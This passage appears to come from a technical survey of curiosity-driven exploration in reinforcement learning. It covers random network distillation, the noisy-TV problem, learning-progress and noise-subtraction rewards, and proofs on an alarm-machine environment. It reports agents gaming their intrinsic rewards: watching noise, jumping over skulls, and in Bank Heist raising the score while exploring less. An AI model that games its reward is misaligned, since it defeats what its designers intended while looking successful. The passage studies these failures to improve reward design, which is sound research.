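4. The program then trains the predictor on the images the agent has seen, so that its output moves closer to the target's.

The target's numbers have no meaning beyond giving the predictor an arbitrary task. A neural network usually makes smaller errors on images similar to those it has trained on, so a large error is a sign that the agent has seen few images like this one. Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits. They trained predictors mostly on zeros, mixed with varying numbers of examples of another digit, and then measured the error on new images of that other digit. The error was smaller when the predictor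 had trained on more examples of that digit.

Only one of the sources of prediction error already described, a shortage of similar examples, is a reason to explore. Random network distillation was meant to remove two of the others, randomness in the answer and limits of the predictor, but not failures of training. The target is deterministic, so a given image always has the same correct answer, and the programmer can choose a predictor that can represent the target exactly. The predictor also doesn't have to predict the next image, so a lamp that switches on at unpredictable moments gives it only two pictures to learn, lit and unlit. A television with ten pictures should also soon become unrewarding, because the predictor has only ten answers to learn.

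One objection is that a perfect training method would copy the target's weights into the predictor. The error would then be zero on every image, including those the agent had never seen, and the bonus would vanish. The method therefore works partly because training is imperfect, and Burda and colleagues reply that ordinary training did not generalise far enough to cause this problem in the digit experiment.

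White noise is harder for the predictor than a ten-picture television because every image is new. The target network's output for each image is fixed, but the predictor's error can stay high because it keeps receiving images it has not trained on. How long the bonus lasts depends on how well the predictor generalises. If the target were a weighted sum of the 400 pixels, the predictor could work out all the weights from 400 sufficiently different images and would then be right about every noise image. Real target networks are far more complicated, and there is no simple way to calculate how many images a predictor needs to learn one.

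### The improvement in Atari games

Burda and colleagues tested their method on six Atari games in which rewards are hard to find. They compared it with an agent that had no curiosity bonus and with one whose bonus came from its error in predicting the next observation. The second agent used the same random features and training set-up, so comparing it with their method isolates the change in what the network has to predict.

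In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the average final score was 8,152 with random network distillation, 2,497 without a bonus and 400 with the prediction-error bonus. An average human player scores 4,753. In *Private Eye*, the three agents scored 8,666, 105 and 33, respectively. They had similar scores in *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and none of them found a positive reward in *Pitfall!*.

The prediction-error agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* had run into a version of the noisy-television problem. The researchers ran the games with "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the player's previous action at random. Near the boundary between two rooms, the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it across, and so could not predict the next image. It ended up going back and forth between the rooms. Similar behaviour appeared in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*. A small amount of randomness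 in the controls was enough to cause the problem here, whereas the researchers in the study of 54 environments from the same year had to build a television to produce it.

Without the game score in its reward, the random network distillation agent consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms, and found 21 in one run. Its game score was not consistently high, because its reward gave it no incentive to repeat an interaction once the result had become familiar.

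### Skulls and lava

Burda and colleagues also observed a behavior they called "dancing with skulls". Once an agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often spent its time near dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that these situations are hard to reach, so the agent has experienced them less often than safer ones, and the predictor still makes errors there.

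The training set-up may have contributed to the skull-jumping. As in the study of 54 environments, the curiosity return continued after the character died, so the agent lost only the time it took to get back to somewhere interesting. Burda and colleagues did not test this explanation or measure whether the behaviour would have disappeared with more training.

The bonus measures rarity, and images of skull-jumping really are rare, so the jumping is not an effect of noise. But an agent that has seen the skull many times gains little by jumping over it again, and the behavior would disappoint a designer who wanted the agent to open the remaining doors.

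In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) report a case where attraction to danger may have greatly reduced the agent's task reward. One of their MiniGrid tasks requires the agent to reach a goal without touching lava. After 10 million training steps, agents without a bonus averaged a return of 0.78, and agents with random network distillation averaged 0.25. Results differed greatly between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Le and colleagues attribute the lower return to the bonus, which they say draws agents to vivid and dangerous places that are hard to predict. In another task, where the agent must find a key and open a door, the same bonus raised the average return from 0 to 0.48.

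### A white-noise television under random network distillation

Le and colleagues also directly tested the claim that random network distillation solves the noisy television problem. Their agent looks for a red box in a three-dimensional maze and receives a reward of 1 for reaching it. It can turn left, turn right, move forward or watch television. The television has no location, so the agent can watch it from anywhere, and each time it sees a new image of white noise.

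The researchers trained agents for 4 million steps, with five runs per method. They compared the intrinsic reward at seven moments in an episode: two of noise, three of ordinary walls and two with the box in view. To put the methods on one scale, they subtracted the episode's average intrinsic reward and divided by its standard deviation. Under random network distillation, the noise had the highest value, above that of the box the agent was supposed to find.

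Le and colleagues' own method adds a memory to an existing curiosity reward. The memory reconstructs each prediction error as far as it can from past errors, and the agent receives reward only for the remainder. When this was added to random network distillation, the agent watched less television, but noise still had the highest intrinsic reward. The average return was about 0.9, roughly 25% better than with random network distillation alone, which implies that random network distillation alone reached around 0.7. Agents with no curiosity reward reached 0.85.

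The last figure limits what the experiment can show about exploration, since agents could usually find the box without a bonus. But it strengthens the evidence that the television did harm, because adding the bonus made a manageable task harder. The researchers also tried a memory that counted hashed prediction errors, but it did worse than their learned memory. They suggest that a count cannot handle white noise because it "always returns high intrinsic rewards".

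Random network distillation has also failed near noise in other tests, though not all of them isolate the cause. In *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents had to open a locked door in a MiniGrid world with a noisy television. The agents using random network distillation and inverse-dynamics curiosity failed, but so did the agent with no curiosity reward. That agent had no incentive to watch the noise, so some of the difficulty must have come from the task itself.

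The grid in *Curiosity-Critic* gives a cleaner comparison, because the researchers ran random network distillation twice with different inputs. When the two networks received the pixels, the final error on the fixed patterns was 6.84, close to the 7.07 of a model that has learned nothing. When they received the agent's position in the grid, the error was 2.22, slightly better than a random walk. Both versions had the noisy cells, but the noise entered the calculation of the bonus only when the networks received pixels. To keep it out, the researchers had to know in advance that position was the right input.

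### Slow fading and no fading

A bonus that fades slowly can look the same in a short experiment as one that never fades, but the best policy in the long run is different. Suppose an agent can earn a task reward of 1 every 100 steps, or 0.01 per step. With true counts and β at 1, continuously watching a ten-picture television yields more than the task until the agent has looked about 100,000 times. For a 400-pixel screen with the simple density model, the task becomes more rewarding after about 4 million looks. With true counts on the 400-pixel screen, watching noise remains the best policy throughout any feasible training run.

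In principle, random network distillation is one of the slow cases, because a predictor that matched the target everywhere would give the agent no bonus for noise. Burda and colleagues say its bonus disappears over time, and *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as a serious drawback. On one of the harder MiniGrid tasks, Raileanu and Rocktäschel found that the bonuses from counts, random network distillation and inverse-dynamics curiosity all fell to very low values so early in training that the agents could no longer tell which actions led somewhere new and got trapped in parts of the maze.

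A 1/√N bonus fades on a known schedule, but the error of a predictor network depends on its design, its training and the other images it learns from, so it is harder to say how fast that bonus fades on noise. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution instead of keeping it fixed, partly so that this convergence can be analyzed mathematically. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, although similar states may in practice have similar distributions.

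Le and colleagues' comparison of seven moments cannot show whether the reward for noise eventually disappears either, because it only ranks rewards within an episode. A direct test would keep an agent at the white-noise screen and record whether the bonus approaches zero or levels off above zero. If it levelled off, watching noise could be a lasting optimum for the agent as built, even though a better predictor would eventually remove the reward.

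## Rewarding progress and discounting noise

A large prediction error can mean that an agent has something to learn or that it is watching noise, and the size of the error does not show which. Designers have tried two main fixes. One rewards the fall in error instead of the error, and the other estimates how much of the error is noise and subtracts it.

### A coin and an unread book

Watching a thousand tosses of a fair coin does not help anyone predict the next one, so uncertainty about the outcome is irreducible, or aleatoric. Someone who has not read a detective novel is also uncertain who the murderer is, but this uncertainty is reducible, or epistemic, because they can find out by reading the book.

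A single observation can involve both progress and noise. Suppose a box holds equal numbers of fair coins and two-headed coins, and someone draws a coin at random and tosses it. Heads has a probability of 3/4, so the average surprisal of the toss is 0.81 bits. If the person already knew which kind of coin it was, the average would be 0.5 bits, since a fair coin gives 1 bit and a two-headed coin gives none. The difference of 0.31 bits is how much the toss reveals, on average, about which kind of coin it is.

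*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* proves that the same split holds for an ideal predictor, one that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. The predictor's average surprisal equals the information gain, which is how much it learns about the environment's workings from the observation, plus the irreducible entropy.

### Rewarding the fall in error

In 1991, Schmidhuber designed a program that was rewarded for learning progress. It estimated how reliable its own predictions were, and its reward was the rate at which it predicted that reliability would rise. He built it from four networks and trained its behaviour with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action. He reported that in an artificial environment with some randomness, it could do better than earlier systems that trained their world models by methods such as random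 search.

Suppose an agent visits a television and a puzzle five times each. Its error stays at 1.0 on the television and falls with practice on the puzzle. The progress reward is the previous error minus the current one, so it starts with the second visit.

| Visit | Television: error reward | Puzzle: error reward | Television: progress reward | Puzzle: progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | – |
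| 2nd | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3rd | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4th | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 5th | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 5.0 | 2.25 | 0 | 0.9 |

With the error reward, the agent gets more reward at the television than at the puzzle from the second visit on. With the progress reward, it gets more at the puzzle, but its total there can never exceed 1.0, the error it started with. Once the agent has nearly solved the puzzle, little reward is left there, so it has a reason to look for another one.

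This repair makes the substantial assumption that an agent should be interested in whatever it is currently getting better at. If the agent's error on a harder puzzle stayed at 1.0 for twenty visits before a breakthrough, the agent would get no reward for those visits and would have no more reason to persist with the puzzle than with the television.

The program also has to compare errors from similar situations. If it compared each error with the one before, an agent could turn from the television to a blank wall and collect a reward of 1.0. It would lose 1.0 by turning back, but only if the program counted rises in error as well as falls. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner avoided this problem in a robot architecture they published in 2007, which sorted situations into groups and measured progress within each group.

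### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues kept the error reward and tried to remove the part of it that comes from randomness. Their network has two outputs. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how much each part of that observation will vary around the prediction. For each pixel, the reward is

(x − x̂)² − ησ̂²,

where x is the actual value, x̂ the predicted value, σ̂² the predicted variance and η a constant. The program averages this over all pixels.

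The repair assumes that an agent should be interested in everything it could still learn, whether or not it is making progress. With η at 1 and perfect variance estimates, five visits to the television in the example would earn nothing, and five visits to the puzzle would earn the full 2.25. But if the network estimated the television's variance as 0.8 instead of 1.0, each visit would still earn 0.2, and the television's total reward would exceed the puzzle's after about a dozen visits.

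Nobody tells the network which observations are noisy. In the simplest setting, its training minimises

½ (x − x̂)² / σ̂² + ½ log σ̂².

Predicting a higher variance makes the first term smaller and the second larger. For a given average squared error, the sum is lowest when σ̂² equals that error. The network can therefore reduce the penalty for a large error by predicting a large variance, but doing this where errors are small increases the sum.

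However, the formula uses the current average error, including any part that more training would remove. If the variance output adjusted to an unsolved puzzle before the other output had solved it, the agent would stop earning reward for the puzzle too. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not subtract only the noise, and that its variance estimates may be unreliable for unfamiliar observations, which a curious agent seeks out.

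The first test used pairs of handwritten digits. A zero was always followed by the same image of a zero, while a one was followed by a random digit from two to nine. An ordinary prediction-error reward stayed much higher for the random pairs. With noise subtraction, the rewards for the two kinds of pairs became equal.

They then tested agents in MiniGrid worlds with four and six rooms, where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. The noise greatly reduced the number of states visited by agents rewarded for prediction error, but had almost no effect on agents with noise subtraction. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, an extra action replaced the game frame with unrelated photographs. With this distraction, noise subtraction did better than random network distillation, inverse-dynamics curiosity and plain pixel prediction. Without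 it, random network distillation and inverse-dynamics curiosity did better, because noise subtraction worked from raw pixels.

### A noisy television in Bank Heist

In all of these tests the researchers had added the noise themselves. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found noise that was already part of an Atari game, *Bank Heist*. The player drives a getaway car around a maze, robs banks and avoids the police. Whenever the car leaves through the side of the screen, the banks reappear in random places. The car can also drop dynamite.

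An agent trained only on inverse-dynamics curiosity repeatedly drove in and out of the maze, dropping dynamite. It could not predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode, so its curiosity reward stayed high. Its game score also rose, because a bank would occasionally reappear on top of the car. Anyone judging the agent by its score would have thought curiosity was working.

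The researchers also counted how many pixels of the maze the car crossed in each episode. This number dropped sharply at the point in training when the score rose. When they added noise subtraction to the same agent, it explored more of the maze, as its designers wanted, but scored worse.

### Measuring progress with two networks

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* returns to rewarding progress with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. One network, the dynamics model, predicts the next observation, and a second, the error model, predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the error model's prediction minus the dynamics model's current error. On random images, the dynamics model does about as badly after an update as before it, so the difference averages zero.

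The researchers use an average for the earlier error because, in a single comparison, an unlucky observation can make the error rise even though the model has improved. They describe the reward as tracking information gain and prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that it is at least proportional to that gain. That inequality alone doesn't rule out a large reward for a small gain.

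The researchers also measure error on a logarithmic scale, so halving a tiny error earns as much reward as halving a large one. On this scale, the puzzle in the table would earn 0.51, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.69 on its second to fifth visits, with the reward growing as the puzzle neared completion. In principle, an agent could keep collecting reward by perfecting predictions it already makes well. This did not happen in the researchers' own digit test, where the reward for both random and predictable pairs reached zero after about 150 training steps. With noise subtraction, the rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then they differed between the two kinds of pair.

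The researchers next compared exploration in a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states. They tested three versions of the maze: one without noise, one with a wall of random pixels, and one with an action that replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited an average of 1,348 states across the three versions, about 95 more than with the next best method. Without noise, agents rewarded for getting far from earlier observations did slightly better, visiting 1,276 states compared with about 1,269 for Learning Progress Monitoring.

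The noisy version of a simulated car-on-a-hill task had a control that froze the car and returned random readings. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and recorded the share of regions that each agent reached.

| Reward | Without noise (%) | With noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
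| Distance in time from earlier observations | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| EME, another distance-based bonus | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Without noise, four other rewards did better than Learning Progress Monitoring. With noise, it did better than the disagreement reward, but that lead is uncertain because the researchers ran each method only five times and its results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Its performance fell by about 12% with noise, compared with at least 33% for every other method, which is better evidence that it resists noise. Noise subtraction did badly even without noise, so its low result with noise may reflect a poor fit to this task.

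The method also scored best in four of six Atari comparisons. In *Space Invaders*, adding the random photographs lowered its score by 3.9%, while EME, the best method there without noise, lost its entire score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Learning Progress Monitoring earned game points within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. As a progress reward should, Learning Progress Monitoring's curiosity reward faded as the agent ran out of things to learn in the part of the game it knew, then jumped when the agent entered a new area.

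### Learning a noise floor

*Curiosity-Critic* starts from a broader kind of progress, the fall in error over everything the agent has seen so far. Measuring this directly would require rerunning the model on the agent's whole history after every step. But if later rewards count in full, most of the terms in the total reward cancel. For example, (1.0 − 0.6) + (0.6 − 0.35) + (0.35 − 0.2) reduces to 1.0 − 0.2. Each visit therefore contributes the error at that visit minus the error that will remain at the end of training.

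The agent doesn't know the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. After each update of the world model, the critic trains on the remaining error. If its estimate for a noisy place is too low, the agent keeps earning reward there, so it keeps returning and giving the critic more examples to learn from.

In the 900-cell grid where visit counts did badly, the critic's estimate was within 5% of the true noise level by step 400 of 35,000. Agents with the critic ended with a world-model error of 1.86 on the learnable half, compared with 2.35 for agents that moved at random and 1.74 for agents that received the true noise level. In the last 5,000 steps, agents with the critic spent 71% of their time in the learnable half, while random agents spent 43%. The noise was easy to estimate because every noisy cell had the same noise level and all the noisy cells were on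 one side of the grid.

A limited model may never learn some regular patterns, and the critic will treat the model's remaining error on them as noise. The repair is therefore based on the assumption that an agent should be interested in what its present model can still learn. By this standard, a book in a script the agent cannot learn to read is no more interesting than the television. The researchers present this focus on what can be learned as an efficient use of a limited model.

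The same experiment included the simplest progress reward, which compares the error on an observation just before and just after the model trains on it. Its final error was 2.94, worse than moving at random. The researchers think a single error after an update is too unreliable an estimate of the noise. The reward may also count fitting an individual image as progress. Suppose a model always moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards whatever it has just seen. On each television image its error falls from 1.0 to 0.9, and the agent receives 0.1. The next image is new, so the error returns to about 1.0 and the agent receives 0.1 again. After a hundred images the agent would have received 10, although the model's predictions of new images had not improved.

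*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* analyses this measure for an ideal predictor in settings where one trial does not affect the next. In these settings, the measure overstates the information gain, but the excess disappears with experience because the predictions change less and less. If a model always updates in steps of the same size, the excess need not disappear. The grid experiment did not test whether this was what limited the agents.

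### Progress and information gain under noise

The same paper compared a surprisal reward with two rewards based on measures of progress. In one task, the agent chose points at which to measure an unknown function, and some areas gave much noisier readings than others. As an agent trained on surprisal, its reward rose while the quality of the data it collected fell. By the end, it did much worse than an agent that chose points at random. Agents trained on either progress reward did about as well as one trained directly on data quality.

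The researchers also used Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a hidden code of coloured pegs and learns how close each guess was. In the ordinary game, agents rewarded for surprisal did nearly as well as possible. In a second version, one unknown colour scrambled the feedback whenever the agent guessed it, and the same agents did worse than random play. The progress rewards still worked. The surprisal reward was the same in both versions, so the noisy feedback explains the difference in performance.

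Other results for information gain are less encouraging. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, built grid worlds with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. One agent kept a table of how often each action led to each outcome, and it was rewarded according to how much it expected its probability estimates to change. It discovered more of the world than agents with other rewards, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to learn its unpredictable effects and slid into the lava.

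Another agent, which used a learned world model called Dreamer, did well with an information-gain reward in predictable worlds. In a world with randomly moving walls, however, it fixated on the walls and rarely reached the goal. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that, in practice, information gain often fails to distinguish reducible from irreducible uncertainty.

The Dreamer agent's reward formula compares the model's description of the current situation before and after seeing the next image, so the reward measures a change of belief about the present, not about the rules of the world. A fair coin toss would change such a belief from even odds to certainty and earn 1 bit every time. The formula should therefore produce the agent's interest in the moving walls, which makes that interest only weak evidence against rewarding what an agent learns about the rules.

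### Progress that teaches very little

Even a reward that ignores pure noise can be exploited. One progress measure in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* is how much a particular observation improves an agent's predictions of everything that follows. Suppose a screen shows a number that moves up or down by one at random at each step, and the agent already knows this rule. If it sees a 10 and misses the next number, the one after that could be 8, 10 or 12, which leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty. If it sees the middle number, only 1 bit remains. The agent therefore earns half a bit per look for as long as it watches, but learns nothing about how the screen works.

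The paper proves that this kind of excess persists in environments where one state influences the next. Its experiments used only tasks without such influence, so they could not show an agent exploiting the excess.

Another objection concerns Schmidhuber's later theory, which rewards a learner for compression progress, the amount by which it shortens its description of what it has seen. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) explains that data that first appear random can seem regular as the learner's compression improves. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) credits Rayhawk with the objection that the theory counts too much as interesting.

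Pseudorandom strings show the difficulty with rewarding progress. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a key into a long string that looks random. Suppose the key has 20 bits and the string has 1,000. Until the agent finds the key, it has to store all 1,000 bits. Finding the right key among about a million possibilities reduces this to about 20 bits, since the agent needs to store the generator only once, so the agent makes about 980 bits of progress. It can then ask for a string made with a new key and start again. If each string had 10,000 bits, the same search would yield about 9,980 bits of progress, although the agent would still have learned only 20 arbitrary bits.

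Cracking the first string may be a real discovery because it reveals how the generator works, but cracking later ones reveals only which key somebody chose. The exploit takes an average of half a million attempts per key, so a 1,000-bit string earns about 0.002 bits per attempt, and an agent with easier patterns nearby would do better to learn those first. This objection to compression progress concerns what a capable agent could do, and none of the experiments above tested an agent on such a generator.

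An agent might also be rewarded twice for the same progress by forgetting what it learned. Suppose it has reduced its error on the puzzle from 1.0 to 0.1, and training on other things then raises the error to 0.8. Relearning the puzzle earns another 0.7. If the program also subtracted rises in error, the agent would lose 0.7 by forgetting and only earn it back by relearning. But a program that measures progress only while the agent works on the puzzle doesn't detect the forgetting, which happens while the agent trains on other things.

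The broader measure in *Curiosity-Critic* counts such rises but doesn't remove the incentive, because each visit adds a separate entry to the history. Forgetting the puzzle after one visit subtracts 0.7 from the reward, but by the time the agent relearns it, the history has two entries for it, so relearning adds 1.4 and the cycle still gives a net gain of 0.7. Noise subtraction has a similar weakness, because the error on a forgotten puzzle is once again higher than its noise.

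A designer who wants an accurate model also wants the agent to relearn what it has forgotten, so the extra reward is often useful. It becomes a problem only if the agent learns to cause the forgetting, for example by choosing experiences that overwrite what it knows about the puzzle. *Curiosity-Critic* warns that agents rewarded for one-step progress may lose earlier learning, but it does not test whether they would seek it out.

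## What perfect maximisers of curiosity rewards do in the alarm environment

A training run rarely shows whether an agent has found the best policy for its reward. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, an October 2026 preprint, Scott Viteri, Laura Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Clark Barrett do not train agents. They design environments small enough to work out mathematically which policies earn the most from each reward, and then examine how well those policies explore.

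The paper is very new, and AI assistants, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, contributed throughout, from framing the problem to the proofs. The researchers take responsibility for the result. They also provide AI-written versions of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Lean cannot confirm that a formula matches the published reward, so the researchers verified that separately. Several of the main results are short enough to check by hand.

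### The alarm machine

A machine has an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. It also has a display and three buttons, one for inspecting and two for playing. The agent's first press puts the machine permanently into one of two modes.

If the agent inspects, the display immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring, then stays blank. If the agent plays, the display stays on but never shows this. It shows a digit that depends on which button the agent presses and a colour that depends on a fair coin. The agent knows this rule from the start, so it has nothing to learn from the display. In both modes, display steps alternate with alarm steps after the first press, and at each alarm step the agent observes whether the alarm rings.

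For rewards that depend on beliefs, the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the alarm will never ring, 1/4 that it will ring at the first alarm step, 1/8 at the second, and so on. A world is one possible behaviour of the alarm, and the agent does not know which world it is in.

### When one policy explores better than another

Viteri and colleagues judge exploration without relying on any of the rewards, by comparing the histories that policies collect. A history is the list of an agent's actions and observations. Suppose someone has a history from policy A and wants to use it to forge one that policy B might have collected from the same machine. The forger knows both policies and may use random numbers, but does not know which world the machine is in.

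The forger's error is the largest difference between an event's probability under forged histories and under real ones, in the world where the forgery is worst. If, for B's histories of every length, running A for long enough can make this error arbitrarily small, then A explores at least as well as B. If B's histories cannot be used to forge A's in the same way, A explores strictly better, and B is "strictly dominated".

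A forger can easily turn an inspecting history into a playing one by picking buttons as the playing policy would, working out the digits, tossing coins for the colours and copying the alarm observations. The reverse requires the report that the agent skipped. If the alarm has rung, the report must have been "yes". But if the alarm has been silent for 1,000 alarm steps, it may ring at step 1,001 or never. The playing history looks the same in both worlds, so any rule for guessing the report will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Running the machine for longer does not help, because there is always a world in which the alarm rings later.

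If a policy inspects with probability s, the smallest possible error in reproducing the inspection is therefore (1 − s)/2. This is 0 for an agent that always inspects and 1/2 for one that always plays.

The standard is demanding because it measures error in the worst world. After ten silent alarm steps, the agent believes there is only a 1 in 1,025 chance that the alarm will still ring, so a player who then guesses "never" will almost always be right. Averaging the error over worlds using those beliefs, with unlimited time still allowed, would have made playing count as equally good exploration. The case against playing therefore depends on wanting an answer that is reliable for every possible delay, or on wanting it soon. Some of the paper's other examples have only a few worlds, and their results do not depend on whether the error is averaged or measured in the worst world.

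### Rewards that skip the inspection

The first reward is a simple version of a pseudo-count bonus, based on counts of the machine's outputs. The machine has four possible outputs, numbered 0 to 3, and the agent gets a bonus of 1/√(N + 1) for seeing one that has already appeared N times. A blank display and a silent alarm both count as output 0, which is almost all the agent sees after inspecting.

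Over 64 steps, an inspecting agent can collect a total bonus of at most about 16.6. An agent that keeps pressing the second play button sees many 2s and 3s as well as 0s, and collects at least 19.5 however the coins land. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any run of 64 steps or more, every policy with the highest expected total skips the inspection. They chose 64 because it makes the proof easy, so the true threshold may be lower. Over an unlimited run, every policy has an infinite total and an average of zero per step, so neither measure distinguishes between policies.

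The bonus for watching the display fades, as it does with the ten-picture television. An agent that leaves the television has lost only time, but on the alarm machine even a fading bonus makes the agent permanently lose the inspection report, because the first press is irreversible.

The next two rewards, surprisal and Square, are for surprise. Surprisal is measured in bits. Square is minus the probability that the agent assigned to what it then observed. An observation that the agent was certain of earns −1 and the toss of a fair coin earns −1/2, so Square also favours unpredictable outputs. Both rewards use the forecasts of an ideal predictor.

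The table gives the average surprisal at each step, alongside the information gain about which world the agent is in.

| Step | Surprisal if it inspects | Surprisal if it plays | Information gain if it inspects | Information gain if it plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First press | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Each display step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1st alarm step | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 2nd alarm step | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
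| 3rd alarm step | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Unlimited total | 3 | infinite | 2 | 2 |

The first press yields 2 bits of surprisal in either mode, although only the inspection report contains anything worth knowing. After that, a playing agent gets 1 bit at every display step from the coin that sets the colour. It also gets more than an inspecting agent at the alarm steps, because without the report it is less sure what to expect. A surprisal reward can therefore give an agent an incentive to remain ignorant, even without noise on the display.

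Under both surprise rewards, every best policy skips the inspection for any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, because playing earns at least as much as inspecting at every step.

Besides noise, the display offers control, which attracts agents rewarded for empowerment. Empowerment measures how much information an agent's choice of actions can carry to a later observation. The two play buttons control the displayed digit, so a playing agent has 1 bit of empowerment whenever the measurement ends at a display step. An inspecting agent has none after its first press. Policies that maximise long-run empowerment, whether averaged or discounted, therefore always skip the inspection and keep control of a display whose workings the agent already knows.

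Viteri and colleagues also examine three rewards for variety, each in a separate environment with two possible worlds. In each environment, one initial action reveals which world the agent is in.

- The maximum occupancy principle rewards unpredictable actions and unpredictable changes of state. The informative action leads to one state, and the alternative leads at random to either of two others. The reward is highest when all three outcomes are equally likely, so the best policy chooses the informative action only a third of the time.
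- State-visitation entropy is higher when the agent spreads its time more evenly over states. In any one world, the informative action always leads to the same end state, while the alternative picks one of two at random. Every best policy chooses the random alternative.
- DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", gives the agent a randomly chosen skill on each run and rewards it for ending up in states that reveal which skill it used. It also rewards varied actions. With two skills, at most one can include the informative action, so the best policies take it on no more than half of all runs.

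### From seeking surprise to seeking information

Researchers had noticed the problem with surprise in idealised agents long before this paper. In 2011, Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposed an agent that needs no teacher and whose only goal is to explore its world. Early versions of this agent sought observations to which they assigned a low probability.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that seeking surprise and seeking information are the same objective in a world without randomness, because surprisal there has no irreducible part. In a random world, according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), noise distracts the surprise-seeking agent from telling possible worlds apart.

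Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, showed that the surprise-seeking agents are drawn to noise and proposed one that seeks information gain instead. If the agent gives each world Q a probability q(Q) before an observation and p(Q) after it, its reward is

Σ p(Q) log₂ (p(Q) / q(Q)),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. A coin toss that leaves every probability unchanged earns nothing, however surprising the result.

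*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) compared these agents on a grid of 100 squares with one dispenser, which paid out at random. Once the agents had learned how the world worked, the dispenser was the only remaining source of surprise, so the surprise-seeking agents stayed there. The information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn, so its reward no longer favoured any action. It therefore wandered at random, which led it to explore slightly more of the grid.

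On the alarm machine, information gain does favour inspection. The inspection report gives the agent 1 bit, and the alarm steps that follow give it another bit in total. An agent that plays instead gains nothing from its first press, but it gains more from each alarm step than the inspecting agent does. Both agents eventually gain 2 bits, which is all the uncertainty they started with.

Any discounting makes the early bit count for more. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, inspecting is worth about 1.68 bits and playing about 1.27. Viteri and colleagues prove that every best policy inspects for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, and on every run of fixed length. The advantage of inspecting shrinks as γ approaches 1, and in the undiscounted limit all policies tie, so an agent maximising that limit could either inspect or play.

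This tie is a milder failure than the preference for noise, because the reward is never higher for the worse policy. The tie arises because information gain is an average over worlds, weighted by the agent's beliefs. As silence continues, the agent considers a late alarm so unlikely that a world with one adds almost nothing to the average, but the standard for comparing histories still counts that world in full.

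### Three bits in stages or four at once

Information gain is one of several ways to reward a change of belief. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter also proposed measuring how far the probabilities move. The Absolute reward adds up the sizes of the changes, Σ |p(Q) − q(Q)|. The Hellinger reward adds up the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities, Σ (√p(Q) − √q(Q))². Viteri and colleagues compare these with a fourth reward, Brier, which adds up the squared changes in the probabilities themselves, Σ (p(Q) − q(Q))².

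Their example has sixteen equally likely worlds, one for each string of four bits. The agent's first action is again irreversible. One option reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals the first three, one per step, and never reveals the fourth.

Under the Absolute reward, learning all four bits at once raises the probability of the true string from 1/16 to 1, a change of 15/16. The other fifteen strings each fall from 1/16 to 0, which adds another 15/16. The total reward is 15/8, or about 1.88.

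Learning the first bit alone rules out eight strings and doubles the probability of the other eight from 1/16 to 1/8. All sixteen probabilities change by 1/16, so the reward is 1. The second bit rules out four more strings and doubles the probability of the remaining four from 1/8 to 1/4. These eight probabilities change by 1/8 each, so the reward is again 1. The third bit also earns a reward of 1. The agent has now earned 3, but two strings are still possible and it has no way to choose between them.

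| Reward, without discounting | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

A single update can earn at most 2 under the Absolute reward, because probabilities add up to 1. Several smaller updates can together earn more, just as a winding walk can be longer than the straight line between its ends. Information gain has no such ceiling, and on average four bits earn 4 whether they arrive together or one at a time, so the agent gains nothing from splitting them up.

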